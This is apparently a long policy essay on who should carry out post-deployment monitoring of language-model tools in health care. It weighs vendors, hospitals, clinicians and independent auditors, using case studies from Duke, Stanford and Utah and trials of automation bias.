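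The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics thinks it could help a developer win business, since device companies would prefer a model that makes their applications easier. The developer could also submit one file instead of answering many separate requests from customers, without revealing trade secrets to them. A developer with a model on the EU market must already prepare documentation under the AI Act, so some of the work is done.

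Leading developers may have stronger reasons not to submit a master file than to submit one. Medical devices are probably a small part of their business. A list of known medical failures could embarrass a developer or, worse, hurt it in court if the list became public. A promise to announce updates could slow a company that improves its models every few weeks. A smaller developer that specializes in health care has more to gain from a master file than the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

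A master file would also help the FDA more than the product maker. The maker can cite a confidential file without being able to read it, so it could still lack the information it needs to design good tests. For monitoring, the most valuable item on the FDA's list is the commitment to give notice of updates, but only if the notice goes to product makers as well as the agency. The FDA could make that a condition of accepting a file. Unless the file became compulsory, though, a developer could decline to submit one, and the maker would have to rely on its contract.

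### Objections to relying on vendors

A vendor that monitors its own product has a conflict of interest. If it finds a fault, it may have to pay for a repair, report it to a regulator and explain it to customers. A company that searches hard for faults can also look worse than a competitor that barely searches. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors are responsible for providing products that keep working well, but that in her experience "that's not always happening".

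Supporters of vendor responsibility can reply that manufacturers already test their own devices and report their own incidents, under threat of penalties. The FDA could also set the thresholds for an investigation in advance, as the hospitals suggest, so that a company could not dismiss a bad result as unimportant. Independent clinicians could choose the sample of outputs as well as judge it, because a vendor that picks the sample can avoid the awkward cases. These measures would help a good deal with faults that appear in the vendor's data, but would do little about harm the vendor never learns about.

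Missing outcomes are the more serious weakness. The maker of a dosing app may see the patient's next blood sugar reading, which is a fairly good measure of whether the dose was right. A scribe's maker sees the draft and perhaps the doctor's corrections, but not the emergency visit three days later. The model developer usually sees even less when its model is inside another company's product. (Its own consumer chatbot raises different problems.)

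Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patient advocacy group, adds that some harms hardly appear in anyone's data. In comments to the FDA, she described extra visits and tests, confusion about why a care plan has changed, and distress when an automated output contradicts what patients know about their own bodies. Another patient, Dan Noyes, who works on AI strategy in health care, asked that companies tell patients when they update a model. This would add observers with little effort, since patients who know about an update have a reason to mention that an app has behaved oddly since then.

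Hospitals could send outcome data to vendors. AMIA's *Washington Download*, the newsletter of a health informatics association, supports continuous monitoring and calls for institutions to share data for combined reports. But someone at each hospital would have to link the scribe's notes to later admissions, remove what the vendor should not see, and answer the vendor's questions. The hospital association asked the FDA to minimize the burden on users of AI devices. Hospitals can reasonably refuse to test a vendor's model, but if they also refuse to supply outcome data, the vendor cannot do the monitoring they want it to do.

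The remaining objection is cost. Paragon Health Institute, a think tank that generally favors lighter regulation, notes that developing AI devices and complying with the rules is already expensive. It argues that surveillance should focus on unpredictable devices that could seriously harm patients, because further costs could slow AI adoption. The burden would be heaviest for small companies, since a vendor serving ten clinics needs almost as many test questions as one serving 1,000 but has far less revenue to pay for them.

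Innolitics argues the opposite for small firms, saying that a large premarket study can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Monitoring would be affordable if it replaced part of that study, but less so if it were added to it. Shared tests could also reduce the cost. The FDA is considering whether independent organizations could maintain evaluation datasets, so that each company wouldn't have to write its own test questions.

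Cost is a good reason to ask less of a company whose product recommends cream for poison ivy, but not of a small company whose product sets insulin doses, because an overdose is just as dangerous whoever sold the app. The most valuable help for such a small company might be a right to advance notice from the model's developer, which it is unlikely to win by bargaining alone.

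## The case for making hospitals and other deployers responsible

Hospitals want vendors to monitor AI tools, but they have much of the information that vendors lack. A hospital can check its own records to see whether a patient whose note said "40" came back with low blood sugar. Hospitals also choose what each tool is for and who may use it, and they sometimes write the model's instructions.

### What the deployer sees and controls

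Duke University Health System built Scout, a tool that uses language models to search and summarize patients' records. In April 2026, clinicians were testing a Scout prompt that drafts discharge summaries. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model occasionally misread doses written out in prose and wrongly added them together. A model with this fault might turn 14 units at night and 6 with breakfast into a single dose of 20. The summaries looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error.

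Duke changed the prompt so that Scout would copy medication details word for word and never calculate a dose. By June, Duke had added the same rule to the standing instructions for all users. No faulty summary reached a patient's chart. A model developer would have had trouble finding this error from outside, and Duke did not need the developer to retrain the model. A hospital that writes its own prompts can therefore correct some errors itself without switching the tool off.

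Hospitals can also see how people work with a tool. If doctors sign 20 drafts in a row at the end of a clinic, they are probably not reading them closely, and the hospital can change the schedule or the training. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track drift and that organizations adopting professional tools check that the tools are safe in the clinical workflow.

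The argument is strongest for tools that are not medical devices. AI scribes usually fall outside American device law, yet 73% of US hospitals used AI to draft notes from consultations in 2025, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). If the hospital does not check the scribe, nobody may. Even device makers may not plan much monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

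### Existing guidance for deployers

The main American guidance comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians. When they announced their partnership, the Joint Commission (2025) said it would promote good practice in more than 80% of US health care organizations. They published their first guidance in September 2025.

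The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) advise hospitals to name the people responsible for monitoring, test AI tools regularly, and match the effort to the risk and the setting. They also advise hospitals to ask vendors how a tool was validated, whether it can be validated locally and how it was checked for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*. A hospital may build its own monitoring system or pay another company to do the monitoring. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, lists further recommendations, such as adding AI incidents to existing safety reporting systems and sending confidential reports, without patients' identities, to independent bodies.

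None of this is binding, according to *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues. In June 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification, which covers monitoring along with governance, data management, bias and training. The certification applies to the organization, not to the AI products it uses, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate. Hospitals that volunteer early are probably the ones that already monitor well, so a voluntary certificate does little for patients at other hospitals.

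British guidance is firmer. The NHS tells organizations that adopt digital health tools to help developers monitor them, assess the effect of any update or new feature, and watch closely any product its developer no longer supports. In England and Wales, a clinical safety standard called DCB0160 makes such monitoring a legal requirement. The NHS also warns adopters not to assume that the developer will bear full liability for harm, because the question is unsettled. An organization that ignores biased results could face legal action under the Equality Act.

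The Norwegian Directorate of Health expects organizations to keep an AI system's automatic logs and report serious incidents to the supplier without delay. If performance declines, organizations can request an update, change how staff use the system, phase it out or buy another. Part of this guidance is based on Article 26 of the EU's AI Act. The article's duties for deployers do not yet apply and will cover only high-risk systems.

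### Monitoring abilities across tools

American hospitals that use AI reported an average of nine uses for it in 2025, out of 16 that Richwine and colleagues asked about. Checking each tool separately is a lot of work, and several tools may run on the same model. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes "capability-based monitoring," which organizes the work around a model's abilities, such as summarizing, translating or clinical reasoning.

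The argument starts with how older medical AI fails. A model that predicts sepsis learns one task from one group of patients, and its accuracy declines as the hospital's patients come to differ from that group. A hospital can expect this decline and test for it. A general-purpose model was never trained on the hospital's task, so its performance depends more on the prompt, the length of the input and how people use it. These factors can affect every tool that relies on the same ability.

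In practice, a hospital would:

1. List its AI tools, the model inside each one and the abilities that each tool uses.
2. Choose measures for each ability. For summarizing, these might include the share of sampled summaries with factual errors and how heavily staff edit the drafts.
3. Screen outputs automatically, often with a second language model as judge. People would review the cases it flags and periodically check the judge itself.
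4. Combine the results from all tools that use the same model for the same ability.
5. Look for the cause when the combined results get worse, and test any fix on saved examples from each tool.

Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital with three summarizing tools that each occasionally leave something out: a scribe, a tool that summarizes hospital stays and one that writes discharge instructions for patients. Suppose staff report two omissions a month for each tool. Two reports would not stand out, but someone who reviewed all six together might notice that every case involved an unusually long record. The hospital could then shorten the input to all three tools. It could also check related models for the same weakness, since developers train many models on similar text.

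The method is still a proposal, and the paper presents no data and only hypothetical examples. Duke's dose correction is a real case in which a fault in one tool led to protection for every user, but clinicians found that fault through ordinary testing of a single task. The case supports sharing fixes across tools more than finding faults by combining results.

Combining results could also hide a fault in one tool. The scribe might transcribe "fourteen" as "40", a mistake that a discharge tool working only from text cannot make. The discharge tool's good results would then lower the combined error rate and could mask the scribe's fault. Kellogg and colleagues accept that the riskiest tools need individual monitoring, and that a fix for one tool may not work for another. Their method would work best alongside some checking of each tool. The hospital would also need to know which model each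 product contains, but the vendor may not disclose this and may change the model.

### Two health systems that monitor language models

Stanford Medicine built ChatEHR, which lets staff use language models with a patient's whole record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of monitoring for two kinds of use.

The first covers seven automated tasks, such as finding patients who may be suitable for hospice care. For new tasks, Stanford builds a test set with answers that clinicians have agreed on. It reruns the test whenever the underlying model changes or its developer retires it. Stanford also records technical errors, whether staff agree with the output, and what they do next. Staff feedback on the hospice tool was 81% positive, and staff made inpatient hospice referrals for 20% of the patients they had confirmed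 as suitable.

Staff can also type any question into a chat window, so no fixed test can cover everything they might ask. Stanford therefore took a 10% sample of conversations from September to December 2025, picked out the 719 summaries in it, and used an automated method to compare each claim with the patient's record. The average summary contained 2.33 unsupported claims, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half the summaries had no more than one.

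These figures count a misdated scan and a wrong dose equally, so they are a poor measure of how dangerous the errors are. But Stanford would have learned much less by waiting for complaints, because only about 5% of users gave any feedback. Griot's *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* similarly found that feedback on an AI assistant fell once its use became routine, and concluded that hospitals also need automated monitoring.

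Language model fees for Stanford's chat window were only about $1,500 a month, but the monitoring depends on skilled staff. The data science team, which works inside the IT department, includes software engineers, product managers and data scientists. Clinicians, faculty and students also help, and the paper has 57 authors.

Duke puts more weight on records and staged approval. Scout logs every task, with the user, the patient record, the response and the sources cited. Over 11 months, 2,635 people ran 80,465 tasks. Staff can save a prompt for reuse, and Duke asks for more evidence as more people use it:

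| Users of the saved prompt | Evidence Duke requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | None beyond Scout's own approval; the user checks every output |
| About 1–5 | Success above 85% for accuracy, completeness and relevance, on at least five patient cases |
| About 6–20 | An evaluation of at least 30 runs, which also covers safety, and teaching material for users |
| Everyone eligible | Approval by the health system, with continuing automated fact-checks and audits by a language model |

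Because each saved prompt has an identifier, Duke can retest it when the model changes and trace everyone who used it if a fault emerges, such as the hypothetical insulin error. But of 752 saved prompts, only two had completed approval for the whole health system. The others were still in use by individuals or small groups, so much of the checking fell to the clinicians who ran them. Five cases is a very small test for a prompt that handles medication, and Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

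Testing in May 2026 found another rare fault, in which Scout could lose its supporting evidence partway through a task and answer anyway. Duke moved the evidence check to just before the final answer and added two tests that run before each new release. It also built an error-reporting form into Scout, because informal messages were no longer enough as use grew.

Neither program has shown whether monitoring prevents harm to patients. Duke did not have a complete series of incidents, and Yeh and colleagues state that they did not establish Scout's effects on safety. Stanford's measures of impact cover staff actions, time and money. The best argument for making hospitals responsible for monitoring is that they know what happened to the patient, but even these two well-resourced systems have made little use of that knowledge.

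Both also evaluated products they had built themselves. Stanford estimates that ChatEHR saved $6 million in its first year, so a hospital, like a vendor, can have reasons to judge its own tool favorably. Both deserve credit for publishing their errors, but an outside check would be more convincing.

### How many hospitals check their tools

Few hospitals have resources like these. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analyzed a 2024 survey by the American Hospital Association. It asked about local evaluation of predictive AI, the older kind that estimates risks such as readmission. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, the shares that checked most or all of their models were:

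- 66% for accuracy, using their own data
- 53% for bias
- 53% for performance after launch

About a third did none of these for most of their models. Among hospitals that answered the question about monitoring after launch, 62% of those in multi-hospital systems monitored most or all of their models, compared with 38% of independent hospitals. The figure was 53% for small hospitals (fewer than 100 beds) and 65% for large ones. Belonging to a system therefore seems to matter more than size, perhaps because a small hospital in a system can rely on a central team. Using the 2023 survey, researchers at the University of Minnesota similarly found that hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to evaluate their models.

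These figures probably overstate hospitals' ability to monitor general-purpose models. A hospital can compare a predicted readmission with what happened, but a clinical note has no single correct version to compare it with. The answers also come from one person at each hospital, and "evaluated" could mean anything from a full study to a quick look at a dashboard.

The share of hospitals with generative AI built into their records system rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Everson and colleagues found that hospitals that consistently did all three checks were more likely than others to be planning to adopt generative AI within a year. But 28% of hospitals that did none of the checks consistently were already using it.

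### Objections, and the case for sharing the work

A small independent hospital may have no data scientist and too few patients to notice a rare error. Kellogg and colleagues concede that such a hospital might not be able to afford their full method. They suggest a "lite" version, in which the hospital sets basic safety limits on the model and staff review a simple sample of summaries by hand. A pharmacist who compared 30 scribe notes a month with the visit recordings could catch a common dosing error, though probably not one that occurs once in 10,000 notes.

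The pharmacist would first need the recordings. Duke and Stanford could monitor their tools closely because they built them and controlled the logs. Most hospitals lack these advantages. Among those that used generative AI in 2025, 85% had tools from outside companies other than their records vendor, while 29% had developed some themselves. The maker of an AI scribe may hold the audio, delete it after a few days for privacy, and give customers only the final note. The hospital then knows the patient's outcome but cannot tell whether the model or the doctor made the mistake.

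A contract can solve part of this problem. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that providers and deployers divide their monitoring duties explicitly when a hospital buys a system. For a scribe, a useful contract would give the hospital the drafts, recordings and model version for long enough to investigate problems, and would require the vendor to announce updates. Without that notice, Britain's duty to assess updates is hard to meet. A large health system can insist on such terms, but a small hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard contract unless it buys jointly with others.

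Hospitals also cannot monitor a tool they do not know about, such as the chatbot on a junior doctor's phone. Bans may make this worse. Duke found that when it restricted who could write prompts, staff developed them in personal documents that nobody oversaw. An approved tool that is easy to use could let the hospital log some of that activity. It would not cover patients who ask a chatbot at home, where there is no deployer.

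Hospitals can switch a faulty tool off, but they could find it hard to do so at short notice. Kellogg and colleagues warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to work without it. They want professionals to practice important tasks regularly without AI, though this takes up some of the time the tools are meant to save.

If hundreds of hospitals test the same AI scribe, they duplicate much of the work. Each hospital has to do some of the testing itself, because accents, note templates and working habits differ. But one team could write the core test questions, rerun them after each update and send every hospital the results. About 71% of US hospitals belong to multi-hospital systems, which could do this centrally. Independent hospitals would need a regional center or a shared service.

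Kellogg and colleagues call for regional collaborations and a "monitoring commons" in which institutions report problems in a standard format. Hospitals would have to log AI use in the same way, but would not have to share patient data or models. For example, if 20 small hospitals used the same AI scribe, each could send a regional center the number of notes it reviewed, the number with wrong doses and the software version. Forty errors across the region, all since the latest update, would suggest a problem with the scribe, which a single hospital with two errors could easily mistake for carelessness.

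The Joint Commission and CHAI would also let a hospital hire its records vendor to do the monitoring. The vendor already has access to the data, but 61% of hospitals with generative AI get at least some of it from their records vendor, which would then be checking its own product. A regional center would be more independent, but someone would have to pay for it, and Kellogg and colleagues have not tested one. Each hospital would still need someone to review local notes and look up what happened to the patients.

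## The case for relying on clinicians

Much of a hospital's monitoring consists of a doctor, nurse or pharmacist reading what a model wrote and deciding whether it is right. The first reason to rely on these clinicians is that they know the patient. An insulin dose of 40 units looks odd to the doctor who set it at 14, especially if the patient weighs little and often skips breakfast. A vendor's drift alarm has none of that information. The clinician can also ask the patient what she injected last night.

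Timing may be an even bigger advantage. Drift tracking, incident reports and outcome studies usually find a fault after some patients have been exposed to it, while a nurse can question a dose before giving it and prevent the harm. Clinicians also owe each patient a duty of care whether or not the software counts as a medical device, so the duty applies to using an AI scribe or a chatbot on a junior doctor's phone. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors who choose to use AI are responsible for how they respond to its recommendations.

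### Checking outputs and reviewing samples

Existing rules rely heavily on clinicians. Congress excluded some decision support software from device law partly because a professional can review the basis for its advice. Scribe makers count on the doctor who signs the note. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which does not yet apply to medical devices, will require high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer.

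Most of these rules assume output checking, in which a clinician reads each result before anyone acts on it. In sample review, a clinician instead reads a selection of past results to judge how well the system works, usually too late to help the patients concerned. A doctor who corrects "40" to "14" in a scribe's note has protected one patient, but nobody learns the scribe's error rate unless someone counts the corrections.

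This distinction helps explain what doctors' organizations have asked for. When Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions, physician groups worried about the lack of human oversight in even minor clinical decisions (Fortune, 2026). The American Medical Association's chief executive responded with a statement whose title stressed the "Need for Physician Oversight" (cited in Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*). Yet the American College of Surgeons told the FDA that vendors, not surgeons, should monitor AI devices. These positions are compatible if doctors keep control of individual decisions while vendors measure the system. Most of the experiments concern output checking, and the results are discouraging.

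### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Researchers in Pakistan ran a randomized trial in 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

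*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors offered sound advice from a language model scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. The second group's averages appear to include three cases with sound advice, so the loss on the flawed ones was probably larger. The trial had no group without AI training, so the training may still have helped, but it clearly wasn't enough to prevent these losses.

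A smaller simulation comes closer to the scribe's problem. Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained significant errors. One draft treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. For each error, between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal with it adequately, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% of the doctors sent a faulty draft unedited and that only one corrected all four. Three quarters of the doctors thought the drafts were safe to use.

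If doctors caught 30% of serious errors in practice, they would miss seven of the ten wrong doses from an AI scribe that made ten such errors in every 10,000 notes. But the simulation had no comparison group, so it can't show how many mistakes the same doctors would have made writing the replies themselves.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether citations help. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions alone, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

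The doctors were worse at resisting the model's mistakes. Those who had been right when the model was wrong kept their answer in 31 of 48 decisions. They kept it in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought no source supported the model, but in only eight of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and because the researchers did not assign citation support at random, harder questions could explain part of the gap. The result is still a problem for a policy that treats visible sources as a safeguard, because a doctor may check the citation and become more confident in a wrong answer.

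Experience helps clinicians resist wrong AI suggestions, though perhaps not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. It is therefore worrying to rely on a junior doctor working alone on a night shift.

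None of these experiments reproduces an ordinary clinic. The Pakistani researchers put errors in half the cases their treatment group saw, and Biro's team put them in 22% of drafts. Real tools should fail less often, but Biro and colleagues suggest that attention fades when most drafts are correct, so doctors could check a more accurate scribe's drafts less carefully. On the other hand, doctors may take more care with a real patient than with a fictional one.

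A randomized trial in actual care offers some reassurance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two groups of notes apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This suggests that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But the trial didn't measure how often doctors caught a wrong assessment, so it doesn't show how well they work as a safeguard.

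### Ways to improve the check

In a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second, although the order might still matter. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

That last result is a problem for the whole case, because if a model diagnoses written cases better than the doctor who checks it, some of the doctor's corrections will make things worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors using conventional resources, while giving doctors access to the model raised their score by only two points. But written cases include the relevant facts. A doctor can know that this patient takes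 14 units without knowing more pharmacology than the model, so checks are most useful when they focus on what the model may not have been told.

The format of the explanation also seems to matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of radiologists, found that they did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when the model listed possible diagnoses, even though doctors are familiar with that format. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in incorrect advice.

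Another approach is to have the system withhold an answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*, a 2025 paper, states the tradeoff in its title. More false negatives means that clinicians miss more cases of disease, and a doctor may read the system's silence as reassurance. For the scribe, a simpler fix would be to highlight every dose that differs from the patient's current prescription. That would direct the doctor's attention to the "40", though none of these studies tested it.

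### Utah's staged review

Utah is testing a scheme in which doctors start by checking outputs and later review a sample of them. In October 2026, Nolla Health launched an app there that prescribes topical treatments for mild to moderate acne after a questionnaire and a face scan. The app may not use a general-purpose model, but the same scheme could apply to one.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the company's three stages of doctor review. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. For patients 101 to 500, the app prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving a side effect or an escalation. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least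 eight. To move to the next stage, the company must reach 95% agreement with the doctors, have no serious adverse events and get written approval from the state.

The table shows how much each stage could reveal, assuming one prescription per patient and reviewers who recognize every error. The figure of 1,000 prescriptions a month in the final stage is a guess for illustration.

| Stage | Cases reviewed | Highest error rate still plausible if reviewers find none (95% confidence) | Chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 100 cases | Chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases |
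|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | 100 | 3% | 63% | 10% |
| Review of every case afterwards | 400 | 0.7% | 98% | 33% |
| Monthly 10% sample | 100 a month | 3% for one month's sample | 63% a month | 10% a month |

The first two stages would almost certainly expose a common fault but would probably miss a rare one, which the final stage would take a long time to find. If the app made one dangerous error in every 1,000 prescriptions, nine months of sampling would cover 900 cases and have about a 60% chance of including such an error. By then, about nine patients would have received a wrong prescription. The rule on side effects helps because doctors review the cases most likely to contain a mistake, provided the patient reports the problem.

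The 95% threshold is also looser than it sounds. With 100 patients, it allows five disagreements, and a system that truly disagreed with doctors 10% of the time would pass about one time in 17. Some disagreements would be harmless, such as over which cream to use, but others could be serious, so the state needs to know what they were about. Agreement can also reflect automation bias if the doctors see the app's prescription before deciding. Agreement would be stronger evidence if reviewers first wrote their own prescription from the same photographs and history. That would be impractical for every note in a busy clinic but feasible for a sample.

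These stages seem proportionate for acne creams. They would be far too weak for insulin, where dangerous errors could still occur in six of every 1,000 prescriptions even if 500 reviews found none. Utah's earlier pilot, run by the company Doctronic since January 2026, renews existing prescriptions for nearly 200 medications, including diabetes drugs. Direct human oversight was due to end after 250 reviewed cases, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*. Even if reviewers found no errors in those cases, the error rate could still be 1.2%. Renewing a stable prescription is easier than choosing a dose, but the doctor may have reduced the dose since the prescription was written.

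The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to send the state monthly reports that include how often the AI and doctors agreed on reviewed cases, along with excerpts from a random sample. The state's Medical Licensing Board challenged the pilot, arguing that it was best placed to judge whether the renewals met the standard of care. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the policy office declined to suspend the pilot, partly because doctors were still overseeing that phase. This reason for continuing the pilot will become weaker as doctors' oversight is reduced.

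Drug Topics (2026) quotes an expert who says that in later phases the AI will decide independently, but a Doctronic physician "will still be listed as the prescriber". A pharmacist who sees the physician's name could reasonably assume that a doctor had checked the dose.

Staged review resembles how hospitals train junior doctors, who work under close supervision until they show they can manage with less. Some experts, including Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, argue that AI prescribers should meet standards comparable to those for human doctors (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Unlike a junior doctor, however, a model can change fundamentally overnight because of an upstream update. After a significant update, a company using such a model should go back to reviewing every case for a while.

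In Utah, clinicians do the reviewing, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring. This division seems right because clinicians can supply judgment without having to build the system that selects cases and counts errors.

### Time, skill and missing records

Careful checking takes time, and hospitals often buy these tools to save it. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and spends two minutes checking each note spends 40 minutes a day on checking. Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI drafts with doctors' own replies in more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors. Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that the drafts often missed clinical context. Editing a draft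 can take longer than writing a reply from scratch, according to a summary from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and found that clinicians nearly always had to edit them and did not consistently save time.

Supporters of clinician review can answer that not every word needs the same attention. A doctor could check doses, allergies and new diagnoses closely and skim the rest. Hospitals could also give reviewers paid time to check a monthly sample, which would take much less time than reading every output carefully. Software may help with the volume. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes an FDA contract to test whether a panel of language models can evaluate radiology reports from a million exams.

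Skill loss is harder to assess. A doctor who always starts from the model's dose conversion may eventually be unable to spot a wrong one, and a trainee may never learn how. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* finds that warnings about trainees accepting answers too early come largely from viewpoint and survey papers. The worry is still plausible, and it matters here because a reviewer who depends on the model adds little protection.

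Clinicians also lack the records needed to see a pattern. If an error occurs once in 10,000 notes, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day might see it about once every two years, and would have no reason to connect it with a colleague's similar case. A hospital could give a small group of clinicians access to the logs, if its vendor shares them. Without that access, a duty to monitor the system would require clinicians to notice problems they have no way to see.

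When a patient at home asks a chatbot how much insulin to inject, no clinician reads the answer before she acts on it. If the chatbot says 40 units, doctors whom the developer pays to review a sample of conversations might well recognize that as a large dose. But they would not know that her own doctor had cut her dose to 14 unless she had told the chatbot or connected an up-to-date record.

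## The case for independent auditors or a public body

Vendors, hospitals and clinicians all have some reason not to find fault with an AI tool. Even honest people tend to look less hard for faults in a product they want to work. OpenAI itself gives protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason to bring in outside testers.

Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, mention two failures of older medical AI that support the case for independent monitoring. IBM's Watson for Oncology gave doctors unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations. The public learned of this in 2018, when the news site STAT reported on IBM's internal documents. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on hospitalized patients and found its predictions "substantially worse" than its developer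 had reported. A similar audit of an AI scribe would be harder, because the auditor would need the recordings of patient visits.

An outsider can also compare products. A vendor sees only its own AI scribe and a hospital usually sees only the one it bought, while an auditor could play the same recordings to six competing scribes and publish which ones confuse "fourteen" with "forty". Coleman and Pencina note that many institutions assessed AI scribes before adopting them but did not coordinate the work or share the results. A shared auditor could avoid much of that duplication.

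The main designs for an outside check differ in who pays, what the auditor sees and what happens after a bad result.

| Design | Who pays | What the auditor sees | What it can publish | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance laboratory (US proposal) | Unsettled: developers or hospitals | The product, run on data from several health systems | A performance report for buyers | Hospitals can decline to buy |
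| Notified body (EU) | The manufacturer | The manufacturer's files, quality system and premises | Little beyond the status of certificates | It can restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate |
| External evaluator under the EU code of practice | Access is free, but evaluators' pay is unsettled | The released model and a version with fewer safeguards | Its findings, after a limited delay | The developer decides what to do |
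| Evaluator embedded in an AI company | Varies; at least one takes no payment | Some unreleased models and internal records | A report, with the company's redactions | The company decides what to do |
| Public network like the FDA's Sentinel | Mainly the government | Insurance claims and health records | Safety findings | The regulator can act |

### The dispute over assurance laboratories

CHAI, the nonprofit that wrote hospital guidance with the Joint Commission, also proposed a network of assurance laboratories, some nonprofit and some for-profit. Each would collect data from several health systems, run an AI product on the data and score it against preset criteria. A small hospital with no data scientist could then read a laboratory's report before choosing an AI scribe. CHAI planned to certify the laboratories but not to test products itself.

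Mark Sendak and colleagues, some of them affiliated with the Health AI Partnership, warned that the plan had an "equity problem", because large and wealthy health systems could dominate a centralized process. If most of a laboratory's recordings came from big academic hospitals, its report would contain little evidence of how a scribe handles the accents in a rural clinic. Julie Yoo, who works in venture capital, and some members of Congress feared that large technology companies would gain too much influence over the reviews. Yoo has an interest in the outcome, since venture capital firms back start-ups that compete with those companies. But it would be hard to trust a laboratory funded by a company that sells a rival to the product being tested.

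Nobody had settled who would pay, either. Coleman and Pencina think hospitals' finances make it unrealistic to expect them to pay. Developers might pay at first, then pass the cost on to hospitals.

One alternative copies the American rules for medical laboratories, known as CLIA. Each hospital would have its own AI unit, led by a suitably trained medical director, and an existing accreditation agency would check the unit. This would solve the problem of unrepresentative data, because each unit would test the product on its own patients. Coleman and Pencina object that most health systems cannot staff such a unit. They add that if every hospital validated every product, the combined cost could greatly exceed the cost of developing the products. They also see no clear way for one unit to warn the others about a fault.

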